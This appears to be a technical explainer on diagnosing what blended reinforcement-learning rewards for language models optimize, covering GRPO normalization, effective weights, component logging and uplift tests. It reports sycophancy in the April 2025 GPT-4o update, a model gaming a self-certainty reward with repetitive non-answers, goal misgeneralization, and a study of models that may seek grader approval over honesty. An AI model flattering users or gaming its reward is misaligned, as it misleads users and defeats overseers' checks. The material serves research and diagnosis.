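# How to find out what a blended training reward actually optimizes

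## What a blended reward is, and what a diagnosis has to find out

A blended reward combines several scores into the one a developer uses to train a language model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, graders score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate sample answers. The developer usually wants several things from the model (correct answers, a helpful manner, refusals of dangerous requests, prose that users like). No single grader measures them all, so the developer builds one for each. Each grader's score is a *reward component*, and the blended reward is the sum of these components, usually with a weight on each.

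Diagnosing a blended reward means working out which behaviors the sum encourages and how training on it changed the model. The list of components is not enough to determine this, because two components that are each sensible alone can together favor a response that neither component's designer would have chosen.

Graders come in several kinds. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a mixture of three: fixed rules that a program can check, reward models that output a score for a finished answer, and generative reward models, which are language models acting as judges. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually complete recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the last stage of reinforcement learning its total was a plain sum:

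$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning part checks mathematics, code and logic by rule. The general part combines a format check with a score from either a helpfulness model, which DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, or a safety model, which it trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The language part is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek therefore grades a mathematics problem differently from a question about a user's health, so even this one-line sum is several rewards, one for each kind of prompt.

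### The training loop

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, makes the mechanics easy to follow. The software takes a prompt and has the model write several responses to it. Each response, or each attempt at a longer task, is a *rollout*. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and put 32 questions in a training step, which makes 512 rollouts per step. Every component scores every rollout, and the software adds up the scores. With K components, in notation close to that of *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), rollout *i* gets the total

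$$R_i = w_1 r_{i1} + w_2 r_{i2} + \dots + w_K r_{iK}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the score from component *k*, and $w_k$ is that component's *nominal weight*, the number by which the developer multiplies it.

A total of 1.3 means little by itself, because on an easy prompt almost any response scores well. What matters is how a rollout did against the others for the same prompt. *Group normalization* makes that comparison. The software subtracts the mean total of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread:

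$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}$$

G is the number of rollouts in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's *advantage*. The update makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

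In an invented example, a user submits a proof with an error in it and asks whether it is right. The model writes four responses. One reward component checks correctness (0 or 1), and another, a user-feedback model, predicts how much users will like the response (0 to 1). The correctness weight is 1 throughout.

| Response | Correctness | User feedback | Advantage at feedback weight 0.5 | Advantage at feedback weight 2 |
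|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the error bluntly | 1 | 0.2 | +0.64 | −0.12 |
| Names the error kindly | 1 | 0.6 | +1.00 | +0.87 |
| Praises the proof | 0 | 1.0 | −0.45 | +0.62 |
| Evades the question | 0 | 0.2 | −1.18 | −1.36 |

At the lower feedback weight, training makes both truthful answers more likely and the other two less likely. At the higher weight, it makes the flattering answer more likely and the blunt truthful one less likely, although both graders give exactly the same scores as before. The effect on the flattering answer reverses when the feedback weight exceeds the correctness weight. This is a change in the *net incentive*, which is whether, and how strongly, the blended reward as a whole encourages a given behavior. The net incentive can't be determined from a single component, and it depends on which responses the model produces.

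The nominal weights don't show what the reward actually optimizes either. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that components whose scores vary a lot can dominate the sum, so a component's *effective weight*, its actual influence on the update, may be far from the number in the configuration file. If all four responses had earned the same total, every advantage would be zero, so no component would influence the update and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, however many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about GRPO in general.

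Developers also vary the formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a method called Dr.GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. It proposes normalizing each component separately before adding them together. Anyone reading reward logs has to know which version the run used, because the same scores produce different advantages under different versions.

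The update works on tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Lambert (2025, revised September 2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO-style training usually gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. The kind answer in the table therefore gets the same credit for its mathematics, its tone and any odd phrase in it. Over thousands of groups, a phrase unrelated to the score should gain probability about as often as it loses it, while one that is slightly more common in high-scoring rollouts keeps gaining. A clipping rule limits how far a single batch can move the model.

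Most setups add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning. The developer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two distribute probability over possible text. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Some implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before they compute advantages, while GRPO code usually puts it in the loss, as Lambert points out, so a reward log may or may not contain it.

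The penalty can also be weaker than it looks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. That means about 25 replacements over the 10,400 steps that produced R1-Zero, R1's predecessor. A penalty measured against a reference that keeps being updated limits how fast the model changes but does little to limit how far it ends up from where it began. To find out what training changed, an investigator needs the copy from before the run, even if the penalty was using a later one by the end.

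Many developers now train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten each behind Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, though he adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the technique. It makes diagnosis harder because an odd habit in the final model could come from any specialist's blended reward or from the training that combined the specialists.

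### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask what a reward "really optimizes" may want to know which behavior the reward scores highly, how the training updates changed the model, or what the resulting model pursues.

The graders and their weights determine which behaviors a blended reward favors. You can test whether it favors a particular behavior by scoring two comparable responses, one with the behavior and one without, and comparing their totals. This requires the graders, their weights and some text to score, but not the trained model.

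What the updates did depends on what happened during training. If a behavior never appeared in a rollout, no update reinforced it, however highly the reward would have scored it. Updates can also have effects that no grader targeted. DeepSeek found that its language component slightly lowered the model's performance, though that component counts words and doesn't check whether an answer is right. And a habit can spread beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded, as OpenAI found when goblin metaphors from one optional ChatGPT personality began appearing in general use.

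You can see what a model pursues, its *learned objective*, in situations that training did not cover. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

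The reward was specified correctly. The agent earned it only by getting the coin, and a complete reward log would have shown the agent succeeding at exactly the intended task. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every training level, so the updates could not favor one over the other, and the agent learned the easier one.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going. The critic, the part of the training setup that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The agent and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin in the same training run.

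Success rates alone could have hidden all this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, but without the baseline, its success rate might have looked like evidence of a half-learned goal.

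When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent generalized far better. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. Both results fit the explanation. A few cases that separate two explanations can be more useful than any number that fit both, whether in training or in an investigation.

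CoinRun agents are small networks in a toy world, so their failure rates should not be used to estimate those of language models. But the same logical gap applies to language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, uses the coin to introduce the worry that a language model may learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as a competent grader is checking for honesty, such a model would produce much the same transcripts as one that is honest regardless of what the grader rewards.

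### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a blended reward shows how hard it is to answer these questions after the fact. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

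OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a short notice titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes a training loop like the one above, with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the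 shift.

The proof example shows that two weight changes can be safe separately but harmful together. The correctness weight starts at 1 and the feedback weight at 0.5. Training still pushes the flattering answer down if only the feedback weight rises to 0.8, or if only the correctness weight falls to 0.7. If both change, training pushes the flattering answer up, so someone who tested each change separately would have approved both.

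OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. Results were generally good on its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Those tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things. The same kind of data had just gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up was likely to do well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favorable results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

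The account is thin as a diagnosis. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". The post gives no measurements of individual components, such as how the thumbs signal scored flattering answers against plain ones, or how much of the update the primary signal drove before and after. It also describes no retraining run with the new signal removed. Several explanations therefore remain possible. The thumbs signal may have rewarded flattery directly, or it may have been fairly neutral about flattery and diluted the signal that punished it. Memory may have contributed; OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The fresher data, which are not a reward, may have mattered too. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the published facts are not enough to tell which are right. A year later,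 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI did publish a measurement for a single component, which is a good part of why that case is better understood.

### Which method answers which question

What an investigator can learn depends largely on their access. A developer can read the reward logs during training, while an outsider may have only the finished model's answers. Several methods work on *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training, so a developer can apply these methods before the run ends.

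| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | During training or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log each component and its share of the update | What the updates did | Reward logs | During |
| Compare each component's scores for responses with and without a behavior, as OpenAI did for goblins | What the reward pays for | Rollouts and reward logs, or the graders themselves | During, or after if the logs survive |
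| Retrain without one component, or trace a behavior to training examples | What the updates did, and what caused it | Training data, graders, weights | Mostly after |
| Compare the outputs of two checkpoints | What the updates did | Outputs only | Both |
| Compare two checkpoints with a crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of both in one shared list of features | What the updates did inside the model | Weights of both | Both, on saved checkpoints |
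| Infer a reward function from the trained model's outputs | What the reward paid for, as far as the model reflects it | Outputs, for some versions also token probabilities | Mostly after |
| Give two copies opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did | What the model pursues | Ability to fine-tune the model | Both, on saved checkpoints |
| Have auditors search for an objective that they have not been told | What the model pursues | From outputs only to weights and training data | Mostly after |

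## Logging each component and measuring its share of the update

Logging each component is the easiest way to start a diagnosis, because the developer only has to save numbers that the training software already computes. If the developer saved only the total, an investigator can sometimes recover the separate scores by rerunning the graders, provided someone kept the rollouts and the exact version of each grader.

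The most useful record has one row per rollout, with the training step, the prompt, the type of task, each component's raw score, the weights at that step, the total and the advantage. A run the size of R1-Zero's would produce about 5.3 million rows, or a little over 200 megabytes at ten four-byte numbers per row. The text of the responses takes far more space, but anyone who later wants to test what a component rewards will need it.

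From these rows the developer can compute, for each component and each type of task:

- the mean score
- the spread within each prompt's group
- the correlations with the other components, also within groups
- the share of groups in which the component varies at all

Each component's spread must be measured within a group of rollouts for the same prompt, because the advantage compares a rollout only with others in its group. Suppose a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half. Correctness then has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the batch but zero within every group, so it has no influence on the update.

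### The effective weight

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, trained a language model to write presentation slides, using four layout rewards, and worked out how much each reward counts once GRPO has normalized the total. Their derivation assumes equal nominal weights, but unequal ones only add a factor. A rollout's distance from the group mean is the weighted sum of its distances on each component:

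$$R_i - \text{mean}(R) = \sum_k w_k \,\bigl(r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_k)\bigr)$$

Dividing by the spread of the total gives the advantage. If we also multiply and divide each term by that component's own spread, we get

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k \,\text{std}(r_k)}{\text{std}(R)} \, z_{ik}, \qquad z_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is how far rollout *i* scores above or below its group on component *k*, in units of that component's spread. The fraction in front of it is the effective weight. A component can therefore gain influence because the developer raised its nominal weight, because its scores vary more, or because the other components' scores vary less.

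Effective weights do not add up to 1, so they are awkward as percentages. For percentages we can split the variance of the total instead:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k \,\text{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}, \qquad \sum_k s_k = 1$$

The shares sum to 1 because the weighted covariances add up to the covariance of R with itself, which is the variance of R. A component's share equals its effective weight times its correlation with R.

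For example, a reward might combine a correctness score with weight 1.0 and a user-feedback score with weight 0.2. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group and feedback has one of 1.5, the weighted standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, and the variances are 0.01 and 0.09. Someone reading only the configuration file would wrongly conclude that correctness matters five times as much as feedback.

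| Correlation between the two | Effective weight of correctness | Effective weight of feedback | Variance share of correctness | Variance share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 10% | 90% |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.13 | −7% | 107% |

If the components are uncorrelated, the total variance is 0.10 and each component's share is its own variance divided by that total. If their correlation is −0.5, the covariance between them is −0.015, which lowers the total variance to 0.07. Correctness then contributes 0.01 − 0.015 = −0.005, or about −7% of the total.

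Although correctness has a negative share here, its effective weight is still positive, so of two responses that users would like equally, the more correct one gets the higher advantage. But the responses that users like are mostly the less correct ones, and feedback varies so much more than correctness that the higher-scoring rollouts are less correct on average. If an update only shifted probability among these responses in proportion to their advantages, average correctness would fall. Real updates change parameters that many responses share, so correctness tends to fall but may not. With two components, the one with the smaller weighted spread has a negative share when their correlation is below minus the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, here −1/3.

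The invented proof example from the previous section behaves similarly. Feedback accounts for about 1% of the variance of the total at a feedback weight of 0.5, and 69% at a weight of 2. Quadrupling the weight raised the share more than sixtyfold, partly because feedback's negative correlation with correctness had almost cancelled its contribution to the variance at the lower weight.

Only averages of these shares over many groups mean much, because in a group of eight rollouts, two unrelated components will quite often show a correlation of 0.4 or more, positive or negative, by chance. The right way to average depends on the algorithm. If the software divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, every group that varies has the same total variance, and the plain average of the groups' shares is correct. If it doesn't, groups with a wide spread count for more, and the developer should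 add up the covariances and the variances over all groups, then divide the first total by the second. In TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, `scale_rewards=False` turns off the division by standard deviation, according to the *TRL documentation*.

A component's share also doesn't predict the effect of removing it. If a reward has only two components, a helpfulness model and a user-feedback model, and they have equal weights and give identical scores, each gets a share of one half. Yet removing either one leaves every normalized advantage unchanged.

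### What training libraries log by default

TRL logs some of this. An older edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists the average completion length, reward from each function, and total reward, along with the average standard deviation of the total within groups and the KL divergence from the reference model. A user's copy of the logging page on Hugging Face has a fuller list, which includes a standard deviation for each reward function. The description of that metric doesn't mention prompt groups, so a developer should check the installed code to see whether it is calculated over the whole batch. Neither list includes correlations between components or a breakdown by task.

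In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a TRL user posted default logs for a step with a mean format reward of 1.0, a mean "hint" reward of 0.69, a total of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 0.53. Format supplied 59% of the total but probably had no influence on that step. If 1.0 is the most that the format check can award, which seems likely, every rollout got it, and the entire spread of 0.53 came from the hint reward.

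The loss of exactly 0.0 that puzzled the user is harmless. By default, TRL makes one update per batch of rollouts. At that point, the policy part of the loss is the average advantage with its sign flipped, and advantages average to zero in every group, so only a tiny KL term remains. The gradient, which changes the model, was not zero in the same log line. The loss curve is therefore nearly useless for working out which component drives a run.

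Another open-source library, verl, computes GRPO advantages from one scalar reward per response, according to a comment in its source code. Its reward function can also return a dictionary of extra information, as described in *Trainer Interface* (2025) from nano-verl, a fork of the library. That dictionary is the natural place for component scores, but the developer has to add them and make sure the training log includes them. The headline metric is a single mean, `critic/score/mean`, which SWE-RL's *core concepts*, a guide for a project built on verl, lists as the mean reward to watch.

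*Training Metrics* (2026), from verl's offshoot for diffusion models, verl-omni, defines the share of groups with zero reward spread and suggests that a value persistently above 0.5 indicates a saturated reward or badly chosen task difficulty. It treats a falling average spread as an earlier warning. Both metrics use the total reward, but computing them for each component would also show which grader has stopped distinguishing between responses.

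### A measurement of each component's gradient

A reward log shows how strongly each component affects the advantage. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) also measured how strongly each one affects the gradient. They trained models on mathematics without an answer key, so both components came from the model itself. The agreement component is the fraction of rollouts that reach the same answer, counting only rollouts with a readable answer, plus a small bonus for format. The self-certainty component measures how sharply the model's next-token predictions concentrate on a few options. Both had a nominal weight of 0.5, but agreement lies between 0 and 1, while self-certainty has a much wider range.

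The method relies on the loss being linear in the advantage. Once each token's probability ratio is fixed, the policy loss splits into one piece per component:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2$$

The researchers computed the gradient of each component with respect to the log-probability of every token. Extending the calculation to the model's parameters would multiply both gradients by the same matrix, which depends on the model. The sizes of the token-level gradients are therefore a good approximation of how strongly each component moves the parameters, and computing them doesn't require a separate backward pass through the network for each component.

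When the software summed the components before normalizing, the self-certainty gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement gradient throughout training. When it normalized each component first, the two gradients were of the same order of magnitude, with the agreement gradient slightly larger. The two runs differed only in how they calculated the advantage. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the model trained on summed rewards scored 46.5% at step 280, and the model trained with separate normalization scored 67.2%. Their peak scores were closer, at 69.4% and 73.0%, so most of the gap appeared late in training.

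The gradient ratio adds little independent evidence, because the gradient at a token's log-probability is the component's part of the advantage times the probability ratio. Apart from differences in response length and the effects of clipping, the ratio of the two norms has to match the ratio of the weighted spreads. A developer could therefore have predicted the gradient ratio from a good reward log, without instrumenting the training code. The accuracy gap is the evidence that the imbalance mattered, though it comes from a single model of 1.5 billion parameters. Norms also have no sign, so they can't reveal two components pushing in opposite directions, but the covariances in the reward log can.

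### Reading a log when each component is normalized separately

In GDPO, Liu and colleagues normalize each component within the group, multiply it by its nominal weight, add the results and rescale them over the whole batch. A component's raw spread no longer matters, so effective weights are proportional to nominal ones. In the example with weights of 1.0 and 0.2, correctness now accounts for 96% of the variance and feedback for 4%, if they are uncorrelated. At a correlation of −0.5 the shares are 107% and −7%, and feedback is now the component on which the higher-scoring rollouts do worse. The correlations are still worth logging because separate normalization corrects differences of scale but can't remove a conflict between components.

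GDPO also changes which groups get zero advantages. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and a style score has a weight of 0.5. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on correctness and 0, 0 and 2 on style, so all three weighted totals are 1. Ordinary GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and in a log of the total, the group would seem to offer nothing to learn from. GDPO puts the two scores on the same scale before combining them, so correctness outweighs style and the two correct rollouts get positive advantages. If the nominal weights were equal, the two components would cancel exactly under GDPO, and the group would have no effect on the update.

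GDPO's normalization also magnifies small differences. If a learned grader gives the responses in a group scores between 0.50 and 0.51, normalization stretches them to the same spread as scores between 0 and 1. If those differences are noise, the noise affects the update at the component's full nominal weight. The raw spread is therefore still worth saving. It no longer indicates how much a component influences the update, but it helps a developer judge whether that influence comes from real differences between responses or from noise.

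Separate normalization seems to help in practice, though not on every measure. When Pan and colleagues added it to their slide training, the share of slides with the right proportions rose from 75% to 85%, collisions between elements fell, and human ratings rose from 3.44 to 3.56. Whitespace and visual balance got very slightly worse.

### Saturation, ties and gates

A component that almost every rollout satisfies has a high mean but little influence on the update. A component's influence can also fade during a run. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tool-calling experiments in which the share of groups where correctness varied fell from 61% in the first ten steps to about 10%. For most of that run, correctness could not affect the update in roughly nine out of ten groups. The log should record shares at every step, because a single share for the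 whole run would hide this change.

Coarse graders cause ties even when responses differ in quality. Pan and colleagues found that when GPT-5-mini, a language model with vision, scored images of slides in groups of eight, all eight scores were the same in about 30% of groups. With their rule-based rewards and separate normalization, this happened in 0.14% of groups.

Ties in one component increase the influence of the others. If correctness is equal across a group, the standard deviation of the total reward comes entirely from the other components, and dividing by it rescales their differences to a standard deviation of 1. If only a style score still varies, a weight of 0.01 produces advantages as large as a weight of 10 would, ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator. So a component added as a tie-breaker can control much of the training once the main component saturates.

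Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, ran into this while training diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once. They rewarded correct answers and speed, measured in tokens per pass through the model. When the answers in a group were all correct or all wrong, only speed distinguished the rollouts. In the all-wrong groups, the model could learn to give wrong answers quickly. To address this, they discarded prompts with no correct rollout and prompts on which speed hardly varied.

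It helps to log shares separately for groups in which correctness varies and groups in which it doesn't. For example, suppose correctness varies in a third of the groups, and speed accounts for 10% of the variance in those groups and 100% in the rest. Averaged over the batch, speed's share is 70%, even though accuracy dominates in the groups where correctness varies.

Gated rewards cause a different misreading. A gate counts one component only if another passes a threshold, and Liu and colleagues recommend it when an easy objective would otherwise crowd out a hard one. Suppose half the answers are correct, half are short enough, and the two are unrelated. A length reward given only to correct answers has a mean of 0.25. If accuracy rises to 90%, that mean rises to 0.45 without any change in length. At 50% accuracy, the gated score also correlates with correctness at 0.58, entirely because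 of the gate. The log should record the ungated length score and the gate's outcome in separate columns.

### Averages that hide a type of task

Components often apply to only some prompts. In TRL, a reward function can return `None` for a prompt outside its scope, and the trainer leaves that function out of the prompt's total. A component's average share over all prompts is therefore a poor guide to its share on any one kind of prompt. Suppose 90% of the groups are mathematics problems on which user feedback has a 5% share, and 10% are requests for personal advice on which feedback is the only component that varies. Feedback's overall share is 14.5%, but it determines the whole update from the advice prompts.

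An older edition of Hugging Face's GRPO guide shows how to combine a mathematics reward with a coding reward, but its sample data label the programming prompts "code" while the coding function checks for "coding". Anyone who copied the example would get no reward for programming, and the mathematics average would still look normal. Counting the scored rollouts for each task would expose the mistake at the first step.

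Some libraries break metrics down by task set or data source only at evaluation. Trinity-RFT's *Monitor Metrics Reference* includes the task set's name only in evaluation metrics. PSRL's *RLVR* guide covers a trainer with verl-style metric names. For training, it lists one mean for the raw score and one for the shaped reward, and for validation it lists accuracy by data source. Validation accuracy can show that a model got worse on one kind of task, but not which reward component was responsible.

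### Influences that do not appear in the reward log

Clipping and penalties also affect the update, but they aren't part of any one component. Whether a token is clipped depends on the total advantage. If feedback makes a rollout's total advantage positive, and the probability of one of its tokens has already risen past the limit, clipping removes that token's entire gradient, including any contribution from correctness that would have lowered the probability. This can't happen with a single update per batch, because the probabilities haven't changed yet. With several updates per batch, the developer should also log the fraction of tokens clipped.

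A KL penalty inside the loss doesn't split by component either, and Joarder and colleagues left it out of their decomposition, along with a second penalty of their own. The KL penalty can still matter a great deal. When Pan and colleagues removed it while training a model to make slides, the total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89, but the model dropped most of the designs it knew and produced slides from a few conservative templates. The reward log alone would have made this run look better, while the fall in output entropy from 0.099 to 0.072 was a sign of the problem.

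Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes training without the KL penalty as common practice. According to the copied logging page, TRL records the KL divergence only when the penalty is on, so a developer who switches it off may lose the record of how far the model has moved from its starting point unless they compute the divergence separately.

### Which tokens each component affects

Ordinary GRPO and GDPO both give every token in a response the same advantage, so you can't use their logs to connect a component to a particular phrase. Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, tries to make that connection. Each automatic check relies on some information, such as a required format, an error message or a reference answer. MRTPO feeds the finished response back through the model twice, once with the information for all the checks in the prompt and once with one check's information missing. It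 then measures how much the model's next-token predictions differ at each position, and gives more of that check's advantage to the tokens where they differ more.

The researchers built this to improve training, but the intermediate scores could also serve as a more detailed log. In instruction-following tasks, when a constraint required the response to end with a given phrase, about 40% of the measured difference fell on that phrase, which made up only 4% of the tokens. Across all satisfied constraints, about 30% of the difference fell on the part of the response that the checker reads, which made up about a tenth of the text. That is much better than spreading credit evenly, but most of the difference still fell elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the accuracy gain over GDPO disappeared, so the positions of the weights carry information.

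Replaying responses made training steps 10% to 20% longer. The bigger problem for diagnosis is that the method needs the grader's information as text. It can't locate a length reward, and the researchers didn't test it on rewards assigned by a language model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come with no reference answer or error message to remove, so the method is little help with the kind of component OpenAI suspected in the GPT-4o case.

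### From the component to the behavior

Even a complete log identifies only the component, not the behavior it encourages. Joarder and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on self-certainty alone, so it made up the entire reward. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 72.9% at step 40 and had fallen to zero by step 200. The researchers had to read the model's answers to find out what it was doing instead. The model wrote a short preamble promising to work step by step, announced the first step over and over, and never gave an answer. Self-certainty rewarded this text because the model could predict it with near certainty.

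Blends are harder to interpret, because a component can have a substantial share and still be outweighed on the behavior that matters. In the proof example, at the higher feedback weight, correctness still accounts for 31% of the variance, yet training makes the flattering response more likely. Only comparing the scores of responses with and without the praise would show that the blend rewards it.

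## Testing which behaviors each component pays for

A developer can test whether a component rewards a behavior by comparing the scores it gives to rollouts with and without that behavior. The difference is the component's *uplift* for the behavior. To sort the rollouts, the developer can use a text search for a single word, but needs a person or a language model to label flattery.

The comparison has to stay within a task. Flattery might be most common on requests for personal advice, where user-feedback scores could be high for every response. An average over all prompts would then credit flattery with what is really an effect of the prompt. So the developer takes each task for which some rollouts have the feature and some lack it, and computes for component *k*

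$$u_k = \text{mean}(r_k \mid \text{with the feature}) - \text{mean}(r_k \mid \text{without it})$$

The average of $u_k$ over these tasks is the uplift for one dataset. The developer repeats the calculation for every component and for several datasets, because a grader may reward a feature on only one kind of prompt.

### From uplift to net incentive

Components use different scales, so their raw uplifts can't simply be added. Dividing each one by the component's spread within the group gives a standardized uplift. The net incentive for the feature is then the sum of effective weight times standardized uplift:

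$$N = \sum_k e_k \, \frac{u_k}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $e_k$ is the effective weight from the previous section. Within a group, N equals the difference in average advantage between rollouts with the feature and rollouts without it. A developer who only wants to know whether the blend favors a feature can therefore compare advantages directly. The sum also shows which component is responsible and roughly what changing the weights would do.

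Suppose flattery has a standardized uplift of +0.30 on a user-feedback component and −0.20 on the primary component.

| Effective weight of feedback | Effective weight of primary | Contribution of feedback | Contribution of primary | Net incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.03 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The weights here are rescaled to sum to 1, which changes the size of the net incentive but not its sign. The blend favors flattery when feedback has more than 40% of the weight. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for the GPT-4o update, because the company published no uplifts for it.

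Effective weights vary from group to group, so the developer should multiply within each group before averaging across groups. Feedback might dominate on exactly the prompts where it rewards flattery, and a developer who multiplied two overall averages would miss that.

A positive uplift in one dataset could be chance. If a component's score were unrelated to a feature, the uplift would be positive in about half of the datasets, so a sign test can show whether the observed split is surprising. With 15 positive datasets out of 20, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, and with 14 it is about 0.12. The test assumes that the datasets are independent, which they aren't if they share prompts. It also ignores effect size. Fifteen datasets with an uplift of +0.02 and five with −0.10 would still give a p-value of about 0.04, even though the average uplift would be −0.01.

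### OpenAI's goblin audit

OpenAI ran this comparison on real training data when it investigated ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". It first looked into the model's language in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

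The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, an optional setting that gave ChatGPT a playful, bookish style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to use language playfully, and OpenAI thinks the prompt explains part of the quirk. But mentions also seemed to increase from one release to the next, so the company suspected that training was amplifying them.

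OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out immediately. It favored outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with the words favored in 16, and a sign test would then give a p-value of about 0.03. With more datasets at the same percentage, the result would be even less likely to arise by chance.

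The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins over training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to conversations without the prompt.

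Reusing the model's own outputs for training probably helped the tic spread. OpenAI feeds some rollouts into supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made common can end up in the samples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

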